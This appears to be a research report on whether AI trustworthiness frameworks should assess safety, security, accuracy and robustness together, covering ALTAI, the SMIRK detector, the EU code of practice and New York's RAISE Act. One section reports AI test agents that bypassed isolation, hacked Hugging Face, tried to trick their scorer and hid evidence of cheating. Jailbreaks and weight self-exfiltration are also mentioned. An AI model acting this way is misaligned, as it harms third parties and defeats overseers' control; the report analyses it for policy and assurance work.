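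Qi and colleagues warn that treating safety and security as one subject can lead people to neglect either of them. In a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama language models, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. A team preoccupied with determined attackers might instead neglect safety, for example by rejecting a cheap safeguard because an expert could bypass it, even though it would prevent many accidents.

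Counting uses of the word "security" provides weak evidence, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word. Medical devices are a better example. Manufacturers in the United States already had to follow risk management rules for safety, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to consider it.

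This history is a good argument against leaving security implicit in a safety requirement. It is less relevant to a heading that names both, with separate questions about each. Separate documents can also lead to neglect, as in SMIRK's 2022 safety case, which lacks security requirements.

Safety and security are most likely to crowd each other out when a single verdict covers both. Lin and colleagues argue that neither property can make up for deficiencies in the other. A combined "Safety and Security" requirement would be easier to defend if it required a separate result for each.

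### Two arguments with links between them

McDermid (2025) writes in *AI Safety and Security* that safety engineering began in the 1950s and cybersecurity in the 1960s, and that the two disciplines "have not been well integrated". McDermid adds that the growing use of AI now creates problems for each separately and for both together.

Johnson proposes a middle course called "independent co-assurance". The safety and security teams keep their own methods and write their own arguments, but they exchange information at agreed points. The technical part of the method has five steps:

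1. The teams agree on shared goals, the meanings of important terms, and when to exchange information.
2. Each team sets out its own process and the information it needs.
3. Each team writes its own argument and identifies the evidence for every claim.
4. The teams link items in one argument to items in the other.
5. They update the links and arguments as they learn about new risks.

A third, smaller argument concerns "interaction risks", which have causes in one discipline, safety or security, and consequences in the other. One of Johnson's examples is a firewall that does its security job but makes an accident more likely because it blocks a "stop" command.

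Johnson demonstrates the links with an insulin pump. The safety argument is that engineers have dealt adequately with commands to deliver too much insulin, and a fault tree supports it. One event in the fault tree is a malicious command. Johnson links this event to the same event in the security team's attack tree, which shows how an attacker could cause it.

In October 2016, researchers disclosed three vulnerabilities in a real insulin pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping. It sent messages without encryption, had a weak pairing with its set-up device, and did not detect replayed messages. Johnson shows how the first two would open new routes through the attack tree to the malicious command. A link connects that command to the fault tree and to the claim about excess insulin, which no longer holds. The safety team can see from the links which claim to reconsider, but not how to repair the pump.

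Company X could similarly link its safety claim about genuine brake requests to the security team's evidence on authentication. If someone published a new hacking tool, the safety team would check that claim but would not need to review the evidence on memory faults. This would give proponents of the "not secure, not safe" argument the main thing they ask for. It would work whether safety and security came under one heading or two, because the links connect individual claims.

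Johnson tested parts of the approach in several small studies. One compared the safety and security principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The two documents had a lot in common on culture, competence and governance, but little or nothing on how to make trade-offs or when the disciplines should exchange information. Johnson then discussed the results with 12 of the regulator's inspectors, who reported that safety cases usually had a clear owner, whereas the person carrying out a security plan often had not written it.

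The inspectors mostly welcomed the approach, but they said it relies on good communication and could add work to small projects. Johnson could not follow the full method through real industrial projects and did much of the analysis alone. The method also lacks guidance on making trade-offs once the teams have found a conflict, and Johnson leaves open who should be accountable if an accident involves both disciplines.

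## Combined safety and security rules for general-purpose AI

Some rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models already put safety and security under one heading. People can use these models for many tasks, such as writing, coding and research. The EU's code of practice for them has a "Safety and Security" chapter, and a 2025 New York bill uses a similar phrase. The two words have different meanings in these rules than in car engineering.

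### The EU code of practice

The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts prepared it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. Twenty-one companies have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

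*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments that apply only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk". This roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, rights or society from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The first is to write a "Safety and Security Framework". In it, the company defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safety and security measures each tier would require. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and explains who is responsible for managing the risks. The Commission's AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

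Before releasing a model, the company must complete a full assessment:

1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. **Analyse each risk.** The company tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity.
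3. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The company judges each risk separately and then the overall risk, with a safety margin.
4. **Reduce any unacceptable risk.** The company adds safety or security measures and starts the assessment again.

### One assessment, two sets of safeguards

The first two steps cover safety and security together. Samwald and colleagues use a single list of possible sources of risk, which includes unreliable performance, the removal of a model's safeguards, theft of the model and weak infrastructure security.

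Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An attacker might word requests to get past its safeguards (a jailbreak), or steal the model and remove them. The developer estimates a 4% chance per year of serious harm through a jailbreak and a 6% chance through theft (both figures are invented). Better safeguards then reduce the jailbreak risk to 1%, which lowers the total only from about 10% to about 7%. A team that looked only at jailbreaks would think it had cut the risk by three quarters.

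Such estimates are as uncertain as the attack rates in a fault tree. The code partly allows for this by letting companies use a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number, and by requiring their safety margin to account for the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards.

In the third step, the company reaches a shared verdict on safety and security by assessing each type of harm, without scoring safety and security separately. Each risk must be acceptable, so a low risk of manipulation can't make up for a high risk of biological attacks. Within one type of harm, a company might still try to offset weak security with strong safeguards against jailbreaks. The code limits this by setting out the security measures in a separate commitment.

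The safety commitment is fairly open. Companies must choose appropriate measures, and the examples include filtering the training data, monitoring what goes into and comes out of the model, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access to a few vetted users first. The security commitment has a detailed appendix with five groups of measures:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, email filters, regular software updates |
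| Protecting unreleased models | A register of every stored copy, encryption, restricted access to data centres |
| Limiting access to models in use | Authorisation checks at least every six months, security reviews of software |
| Insider threats | Background checks, isolated environments for models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Outside security reviews, test attacks, rewards for reporting flaws |

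A company may replace a listed measure only with one that achieves the same objective.

The company must also state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and an outside group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Car engineers use similar factors, such as time and expertise, to rate attacks in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Under the code, the company instead starts with a minimum level of attacker and designs its defences to stop attackers at that level.

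After the assessment, the code combines safety and security mainly in the paperwork. The company sends the AI Office one "Safety and Security Model Report", which describes the two sets of measures separately. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template based mainly on the code. It has the same structure, with one risk assessment followed by separate parts on safety and security measures.

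| Part of the chapter | What safety and security share |
|---|---|
| Identifying and analysing risks | An analysis |
| Deciding whether risks are acceptable | A verdict on each risk and on the total |
| Choosing safeguards | A common aim, with separate commitments |
| Framework and Model Report | A document |
| Reporting serious incidents | A process, with deadlines that depend on the harm |

One of the two sets of safeguards can apply without the other. If a company makes a model available for anyone to download, the safety commitment still applies to that model, but the security commitment no longer does because there is nothing left to steal.

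The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), by contrast, covers only security. In an earlier consultation, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the government said it was focusing on cyber security risks to AI. It excluded safety and the cyber security risks that come from AI, such as a model that helps hackers. The EU chapter covers all three.

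### How the meanings differ from car engineering

Car engineers treat a driver's foreseeable misuse as a safety matter. Under the EU code, safety also covers deliberate use of a model to hurt others, where the harm may come from the model doing exactly what its user wants.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, found that the AI Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the code based on it requires cybersecurity and extensive measures against misuse.

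Security in the code mostly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Someone who steals them can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the stolen copy. The theft of SMIRK's network would mainly cost its owner money, but a stolen model that can help design weapons could contribute to many deaths.

Some events therefore change category:

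| Event | Car engineering | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tricks the system into doing harm | Security | Safety measures must resist it |
| Someone steals the trained network | Security, mainly a financial loss | Security, as a possible cause of large-scale harm |
| Someone leaks the network by accident | Not a safety hazard or a deliberate attack | Security |
| The system tries to escape its restrictions | Not normally considered | Both |

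The accidental leak is in the table because Samwald and colleagues include it in their definition of "insider threats". The same definition covers hostile operations by AI models, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Loss of human control is one of the four compulsory risks, so companies also have to cover this kind of escape in their risk assessment.

The argument "if it's not secure, it's not safe" is stronger for general-purpose AI than for cars. A forged brake request defeats one safety function, while the theft of a model's weights can defeat nearly all of its safeguards at once. This is a good reason to analyse safety and security together, but it only partly supports the "Safety and Security" heading that Borg and colleagues proposed in 2021, because the EU heading covers different problems. The EU chapter also requires a joint assessment, rather than just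 putting questions side by side.

### New York's change of wording

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, used a similar phrase. It required large developers to write a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a "frontier" model, one of the largest and most expensive to train. The protocol had to describe cybersecurity measures, a testing procedure and protections against "critical harm", and name senior staff responsible for compliance. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. The bill also banned developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

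The phrase is no longer in the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that developers must now publish a "frontier AI framework" instead, the term used in California's law.

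The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), lists ten topics for the framework. One is cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Others include risk thresholds, third-party assessments, and risks from a company's internal use of its own models. The framework therefore still covers both safety and security, although its name mentions neither. The section no longer contains the ban on deployment, so a developer must explain how it reviews risks before deploying a model but need not meet a legal standard of acceptable risk under this section.

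The new definition of an incident may matter more than the new name. The 2025 bill counted the theft of model weights as a "safety incident" if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original text, counts the theft of weights or unauthorised access to them as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury.

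If someone stole a model that can help make weapons but had not yet used it, the developer would probably have had to report the theft within 72 hours under New York's 2025 wording. Under the new wording, the developer could probably wait until somebody got hurt, when a warning would be much less useful. The EU code does better here because it includes the theft of weights among the serious cybersecurity breaches that companies must report within five days. Both New York definitions use only the word "safety", but only the 2025 one covers a dangerous security failure before anyone gets hurt.

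### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how an automated program scored the test so that they could trick it.

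The investigators inferred this from the agents' written reasoning. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went. Their findings on scale and motive are still the best independent evidence about the event.

Lin and colleagues divide the two fields by intent, assigning unintended harm to safety and intentional attacks to security. This case is hard to classify that way. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, so for OpenAI this was unintended harm by its own system, but for Hugging Face it was a deliberate intrusion by outsiders. The agents worked towards a goal and recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Classifying the event therefore depends on whether an AI agent's purpose counts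 as intent, and both companies had to respond without waiting for an answer to that question.

The two companies' leaders described the breach in different terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew a lesson about "AI safety", according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026).

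It is more useful to ask what needed protection, as Bloomfield and colleagues do. OpenAI had to protect the outside world from its agents, which is safety, and Hugging Face had to protect its platform from the outside world, which is security. This division assigns work to both companies regardless of what the agents intended. However, it does not show every remedy needed, because OpenAI also needed security techniques, such as isolating the agents, to achieve safety.

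The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes both security and safety work. The company is strengthening the security of its research infrastructure, monitoring its models' reasoning more closely, and working on alignment, which means training models to behave as their developers intend. A security team working alone might have built better barriers around agents that would still try to get past them, while a team concerned only with alignment might have left the barriers weak.

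The EU code's reporting rules do not depend on intent. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, whether or not a person directed the model. But the rules may not have applied to this incident, because the AI Act's duties for these models begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also points out that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. This gap would remain whether the rules treated safety and security together or separately.

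New York's law does cover internal use, but it was not yet in force, and its definition of a critical safety incident might not have included the intrusion either. Without death, injury or catastrophic harm, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether the intrusion met this test is arguable. The agents tried to hide evidence of cheating, but Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

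### Cisco's combined taxonomy

Companies that sell security products have also begun to combine safety and security. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* from December 2025 classifies the things that can go wrong with AI systems. Cisco defines security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines safety as systems behaving ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values, which is much broader than the absence of unacceptable risk of harm.

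Cisco's taxonomy has two parts. One covers technical threats and contains 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 more specific variants. The other has 25 categories of harmful content that people might enter or an AI system might produce. Cisco joined them because attackers often combine the two. For example, one attack might both get past a chatbot's content filter and steal private training data.

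This gives security testers and content moderators a common vocabulary, which could help them notice such combinations. But the two lists remain separate, and the taxonomy does not provide a joint risk rating or verdict. It also fits physical systems such as SMIRK poorly. Braking for a pedestrian who isn't there is unreliable behaviour, so it falls under Cisco's definition of safety, but it is not harmful content and need not involve an attacker.

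Cisco compares its framework with four alternatives on seven points, and only its own gets full marks on every point. Since Cisco chose the points and did the rating, the comparison is weak evidence of which framework is best. The company also calls the framework the "AI Security Framework" for short, which leaves out safety, the half a security company might be more likely to neglect.

Other researchers group the attributes differently. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of AI agents by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses two main headings, "Safety and Robustness" and "Privacy and System Security". It separates safety from security, which Borg and colleagues wanted to join, and groups robustness with safety rather than with accuracy.

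## Whether accuracy and robustness can be assessed apart from safety and security

In 2021, Borg and colleagues suggested separate headings for "Accuracy and Robustness" and "Safety and Security", but they did not ask whether a team could complete the first without the second. Developers can measure a network's accuracy with only a set of labelled images. But 95% accuracy is evidence about a car's safety only after someone has worked out which mistakes hurt people, and a figure for robustness against attack depends on what the attacker can do.

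### Natural, boundary and robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define three kinds of error for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes:

- **Natural error** is the share of inputs the model gets wrong when nothing disturbs them.
- **Robust error** is the share it gets wrong for at least one allowed disturbance. Leaving the input alone counts as allowed, so robust error is never lower than natural error.
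- **Boundary error** is the share it gets right undisturbed but that some allowed disturbance can turn wrong. These inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes.

Every input that counts towards robust error is either wrong from the start or can be turned wrong, so:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Suppose Company X tests a detector on 1,000 images that each show a pedestrian. The detector gets 950 right without an attack, and it still gets 720 of those right under attack (all figures are invented).

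| Result | Images | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong undisturbed | 50 | Natural: 5% |
| Right undisturbed, wrong under attack | 230 | Boundary: 23% |
| Wrong under attack in total | 280 | Robust: 28% |

Splitting robust error this way is useful because another detector could have the same 28% robust error but with 25% natural error and 3% boundary error. It would mainly need better training on ordinary images, while Company X's detector mainly needs protection against manipulation.

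Robust error has no fixed value until someone decides which disturbances to allow. Researchers usually set a budget, such as changing each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people can barely notice. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) gives these results for one network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

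| Largest allowed change (steps of 255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 89.0% | 82.6% | 69.4% | 48.3% |

The network's natural error is about 6% throughout, but its robust error can be anything from 6% to 52%, depending on the budget.

Tests also tend to underestimate robust error. Nobody can try every allowed disturbance, so the 720 images in the example survived only the attacks Company X thought of. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. In most cases, earlier tests had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

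### From error rates to harm

The 5%, 23% and 28% in the example are not safety results. All 1,000 images show a pedestrian, so every error is a missed pedestrian. The test does not measure false alarms, although SMIRK's developers considered ghost braking the main hazard.

How often each of the two errors occurs also depends on a confidence threshold that developers choose. SMIRK's network gives each detection a confidence score and ignores detections below the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed pedestrians. Borg and colleagues (2022) chose a threshold of 0.448 to keep false alarms within their limit of 0.1% per image. Changing the threshold shifts risk between the pedestrian in front of the car and the people in the car behind.

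A detection error does not always make a vehicle act wrongly. SMIRK's network draws a box around each pedestrian, and the team counted a detection as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. A badly fitting box around a real pedestrian therefore counted as a false positive, even though braking would have been right.

Correct recognition does not guarantee a safe outcome either. The team ran 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), which hardly slowed down before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 metres per second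 to about 3.

Safety also depends on the rest of the system. Even a perfect network can't help if the radar misses the pedestrian, and a driver who is paying attention may brake even if the network fails. If the network misses a pedestrian in one image, it gets another image a tenth of a second later, after a car at 70 km/h has travelled about 2 metres. Twenty misses in a row would be far more dangerous than twenty spread over different encounters, though both give the same error rate. The team therefore also limited how often the network could miss a pedestrian more than once in five consecutive images.

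### SMIRK's safety cage

The safety cage shows how much the choice between errors depends on the hazard. Its main part is an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses the image around a detected object by about 97% and then rebuilds it. It learned from the training images, so it rebuilds familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, the cage rejects the detection and the car does not brake.

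The 2021 study is inconsistent about which error the cage guards against. Borg and colleagues write in one place that it mitigates the hazards of false negatives, which are missed pedestrians, and in another that it aims to reduce false positives. The second description fits the design better, because the cage can only stop the car from braking. The first could make sense if the cage also checked images in which the network had found no pedestrian, since the 2021 plan was to hand control to the driver whenever the cage rejected an image. But the driver would have less than four seconds to react, and in the 2022 version the cage checks an image only after the network has found a pedestrian.

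The 2022 results show what the cage did to images of objects within 80 metres, in data that the team had kept apart for the final check:

| | Without the cage | With the cage |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| All errors | 540 | 2,995 |

The cage increased the total number of recognition errors more than fivefold, adding nine misses for every false positive it removed. About half of the original false positives were children detected with badly fitting boxes. Only the other half, which were pyramids, could have caused ghost braking.

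The cage might still be worth having, because ghosts are the more serious hazard and the network exceeded the limit on false positives without it. But this reasoning depends on the hazard analysis, and someone who had only the accuracy figures would remove the cage.

The additional misses were also very unevenly distributed. The images showed a woman, a child and a male construction worker in roughly equal numbers. With the cage, misses rose from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. The training images included no construction workers, so the cage probably rejected him because he looked unfamiliar.

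All the additional misses happened within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues report a miss rate of 3.2% within that range, well below their limit of 7%. For children, whom they considered the most difficult group and checked separately, the rate was 0.81%. They did not give a separate rate for the construction worker, but their figures imply that it was above 8%, and so over the limit. SMIRK therefore met its overall target even though it did worst on the construction worker, whose job may involve standing in the road.

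A rejection by the cage is more serious than an ordinary miss because the cage then treats the object as an anomaly in every later image, so SMIRK cannot brake for it later. In the simulator, SMIRK braked in time in all four scenarios with the construction worker, but four scenarios are too few to rule out a problem that affects about one image in twelve.

### Robustness to noise, new conditions and attacks

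Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, recommend asking two questions about any claim of robustness: which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and what has to leave it unchanged. For SMIRK, the first answer might be the miss rate, the false alarm rate or both. The second could be any of three kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Example for SMIRK | What a test has to specify |
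|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Specks in the camera image | The type and strength of the noise |
| New conditions | Dusk, drizzle or unfamiliar clothes | Which conditions the car may encounter |
| Deliberate attack | A jacket with a pattern that hides its wearer | What the attacker knows and can change, and by how much |

Passing a test for one of these does not establish robustness to the others. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple task that helps explain why noise and attacks differ. A classifier has to choose between two classes using thousands of weak clues, each barely better than chance. It can be right more than 99% of the time by averaging them.

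Suppose a classifier averages 10,000 clues, and the average favours the right class by 0.03. Random noise that moves each clue up or down by 0.06 mostly cancels out, typically changing the average by only 0.0006. An attacker who moves every clue by 0.06 in the wrong direction changes the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. A noise test would not reveal this weakness, even though it changes each clue by the same amount as the attack.

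Resistance to attacks up to a given size guarantees resistance to accidental changes only up to that same size. If no change of up to 8 steps can make the network miss a pedestrian in a given image, then random noise of that size can't either. But fog and dusk can change an image by much more than 8 steps, so resistance to small attacks is no evidence that the network works in fog.

New conditions cause problems of their own because networks learn shortcuts. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes how a model can become more accurate by relying on correlations that hold only in its training environment. SMIRK's training images all have the sun overhead, so its network might learn to look for the short shadow around a pedestrian's feet. That would work at noon but fail in the evening, even without noise or an attacker.

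Robustness to one attack does not even establish robustness to others. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted the worst result across all attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

The usual tests may also leave out the most practical attacks on a car. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, point out that it is easy to fool a face recognition system by wearing patterned glasses but hard to alter an image in the system's memory. Similarly, printing a pattern on a jacket would be easier than editing SMIRK's camera images. The jacket can completely change the pixels it covers but no others, so a test that slightly changes every pixel does not measure its effect.

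Accuracy is a better guide to robustness when the disturbance is random. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tested models that combine several types of data, such as images and sound. The models that were more accurate on clean data tended to remain more accurate on imperfect data, although several of the best lost accuracy faster than the others.

### Whether accuracy and robustness trade off

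If making a model more robust makes it less accurate, assessors have a good reason to look at the two together. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that it is in their constructed task. Besides the weak clues, the task has one strong clue that points to the right class 95% of the time. The attacker can reverse the weak clues but can't change the strong one enough to reverse it. Consider a classifier that is 99% accurate on undisturbed inputs:

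1. The strong clue is wrong for 5% of inputs. The classifier may be wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it has to follow the weak clues in at least four-fifths of these cases.
2. The attacker takes an input on which all the clues are right and reverses the weak ones. It now looks exactly like an input from the other class whose strong clue is wrong.
3. The classifier again follows the weak clues at least four-fifths of the time, and this time they mislead it. It can therefore be right for at most one-fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs. The remaining inputs can't raise this maximum.

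A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without the attack. In this task, giving up 4 points of ordinary accuracy therefore gains at least 76 points under attack.

Zhang and colleagues gave a more extreme example, in which a line is divided into narrow strips that alternate between two classes. Each strip is as wide as the largest allowed change, so an attacker can push any point into the next strip. A classifier that gets every point right has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has 50% for both. Their training method, TRADES, lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness by adjusting a weight.

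*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) replies that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" in image classification. If images from different classes are far enough apart, an attacker who can make only small changes can't turn one into the other, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. The researchers measured the distances in standard image sets and found them large enough, which would mean that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

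This is a good answer to the claim that the trade-off is inevitable, but the measurements cover only particular sets of images, not every image a camera might record. A pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk may differ from the background by only a few brightness steps, so images with and without that pedestrian could be too similar for any detector to be robust. Developers can also know that a good classifier exists without knowing how to train one.

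So far, the models that developers have trained mostly do show a trade-off. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with models trained in the standard way. These were the most robust ones on three image sets:

| Image set | Budget (steps of 255) | Robust model, undisturbed | Robust model, under attack | Best standard model, undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
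| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap exists because the best standard models have better designs. When Bunzel compared models with the same or similar designs, the average accuracy loss fell to between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the test. Only two robust models were more accurate than their standard counterparts, by about 0.4 points each. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the comparison does not include recent progress.

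Some of that progress improves both accuracy and robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that using weaker attacks in training for images close to the decision boundary did not make the model less robust. With this and a second change, a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.9% to 83.7% on unaltered images and from 46.7% to 47.9% under attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a model that reached 76.6% under attack on CIFAR-10 without training on attacked images. This figure is not directly comparable with the 75.3% in the table because the model contains randomness and so needed a different version of the attack test.

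The trade-off between accuracy and robustness can depend on the size of the network. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, the researchers increased the share of undisturbed images used to train two networks. The larger network became 0.4 points more accurate on undisturbed CIFAR-10 images but 1.6 points less accurate under the strongest attack. The smaller network improved on both, by 0.7 and 1.4 points.

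The relationship between accuracy and robustness also depends on what "robustness" means and how much data there is. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) notes that the two probably go together if robustness means tolerating wrong labels in the training data. Training a model to resist attacks may increase accuracy when there is little data but is likely to reduce it when there is a lot.

The trade-off looks like a common drawback of present methods rather than a law, though *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls it "hard to handle". The trade-off supports the first half of the 2021 proposal, because an assessor who sees only the accuracy figure or only the robustness figure can't tell how much of the other the developer gave up. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) already treats robustness and accuracy as one requirement and mentions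 the trade-off. However, nearly all these experiments use photographs with small changes to the pixels, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a pedestrian detector would lose if it were made resistant to jackets printed with adversarial patterns.

### What each measurement needs

An "Accuracy and Robustness" team could do some of its work alone and would need information from safety or security specialists for the rest:

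| Measurement | What it needs besides the model and test data |
|---|---|
| Natural error | A description of the intended conditions |
| Misses and false alarms, counted separately | The same, plus a hazard analysis to set a limit for each |
| Error under random noise | A realistic type and strength of noise |
| Error in new conditions | A list of conditions that matter, partly from the hazard analysis |
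| Robust error | An attacker model: what the attacker knows and can change |
| Collisions and ghost braking | A hazard analysis and tests of the whole system |

Natural error and error under random noise can describe a model on their own. A company can use them to compare two networks or to notice that an update has made one worse, but they can't show that either network is good enough to use in a car.

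Robust error has no meaning without an attacker model, however a framework classifies adversarial examples. A safety team can supply part of that model by explaining which wrong outputs are dangerous. For SMIRK, an attack that makes the network detect a nonexistent pedestrian may matter more than one that hides a real pedestrian. The security team has to supply the rest, such as whether an attacker can access the image data or can only print an adversarial pattern on a jacket.

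Developers can easily choose a pass mark without analysing the relevant hazards or attackers. SMIRK's developers took their 93% accuracy target from an example in the University of York's framework for machine-learning safety. They later checked in the simulator that the target was adequate for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from their own hazard analysis. A separate heading for accuracy and robustness would encourage such borrowing unless it also required companies to explain which hazard or attacker each limit is meant to address.

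## What the split changes in trustworthiness assessment frameworks

Splitting ALTAI's second requirement (REQ2) into "Accuracy and Robustness" and "Safety and Security" could change what an assessment reveals, because headings affect which specialists see which questions and which results count toward the same score. The questions themselves would stay the same, so Company X would still have to find out how often SMIRK misses pedestrians and who might attack it.

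### How unbalanced ALTAI is

Borg and colleagues suggested the split because the size of REQ2 makes the assessment unbalanced. ALTAI doesn't number its questions, but by the team's own numbering, REQ2 has 21 of the 69 main questions, or about 30%.

| Requirement | Main questions | Main questions and sub-questions | Main questions relevant to driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 11 | 19 | 8 |
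| Technical robustness and safety (REQ2) | 21 | 33 | 21 |
| Privacy and data governance | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Transparency | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | 25 | 6 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Accountability | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| **Total** | **69** | **126** | **51** |

The middle column of figures counts every sub-question in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's list, but not the tick-box options, such as types of attack. The last column leaves out the questions that Borg's team considered irrelevant to driver assistance, such as those about users becoming addicted to the system.

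Counting main questions alone exaggerates the imbalance, because with sub-questions included, REQ2's share falls to 26% and it is only about a third longer than the fairness requirement. For SMIRK, however, the imbalance is worse than that count suggests, because Borg's team set aside 18 main questions, none of them in REQ2, which leaves REQ2 with 41% of the rest. The complaint fits driver assistance better than AI in general. A company that sells recruitment software would probably spend much more time on fairness.

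The length of REQ2 isn't necessarily a fault, either. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) review ALTAI in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* and take the number of questions in REQ2 as a sign of how urgent the expert group considered risk and safety. The number a company answers also varies, because ALTAI's web version skips some questions depending on earlier answers.

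### Where each question would go

The simplest way to sort the questions is to keep the four existing subsections intact, though this is an inference and not a plan from Borg's team. "Safety and Security" would get the six main questions on security and the five on general safety. "Accuracy and Robustness" would get the five on accuracy and the five on reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility. The two requirements would then have 11 and 10 main questions, in line with the 11 on human agency and the 10 on fairness. Counting sub-questions, they would have 19 and 14, and fairness would become the longest requirement.

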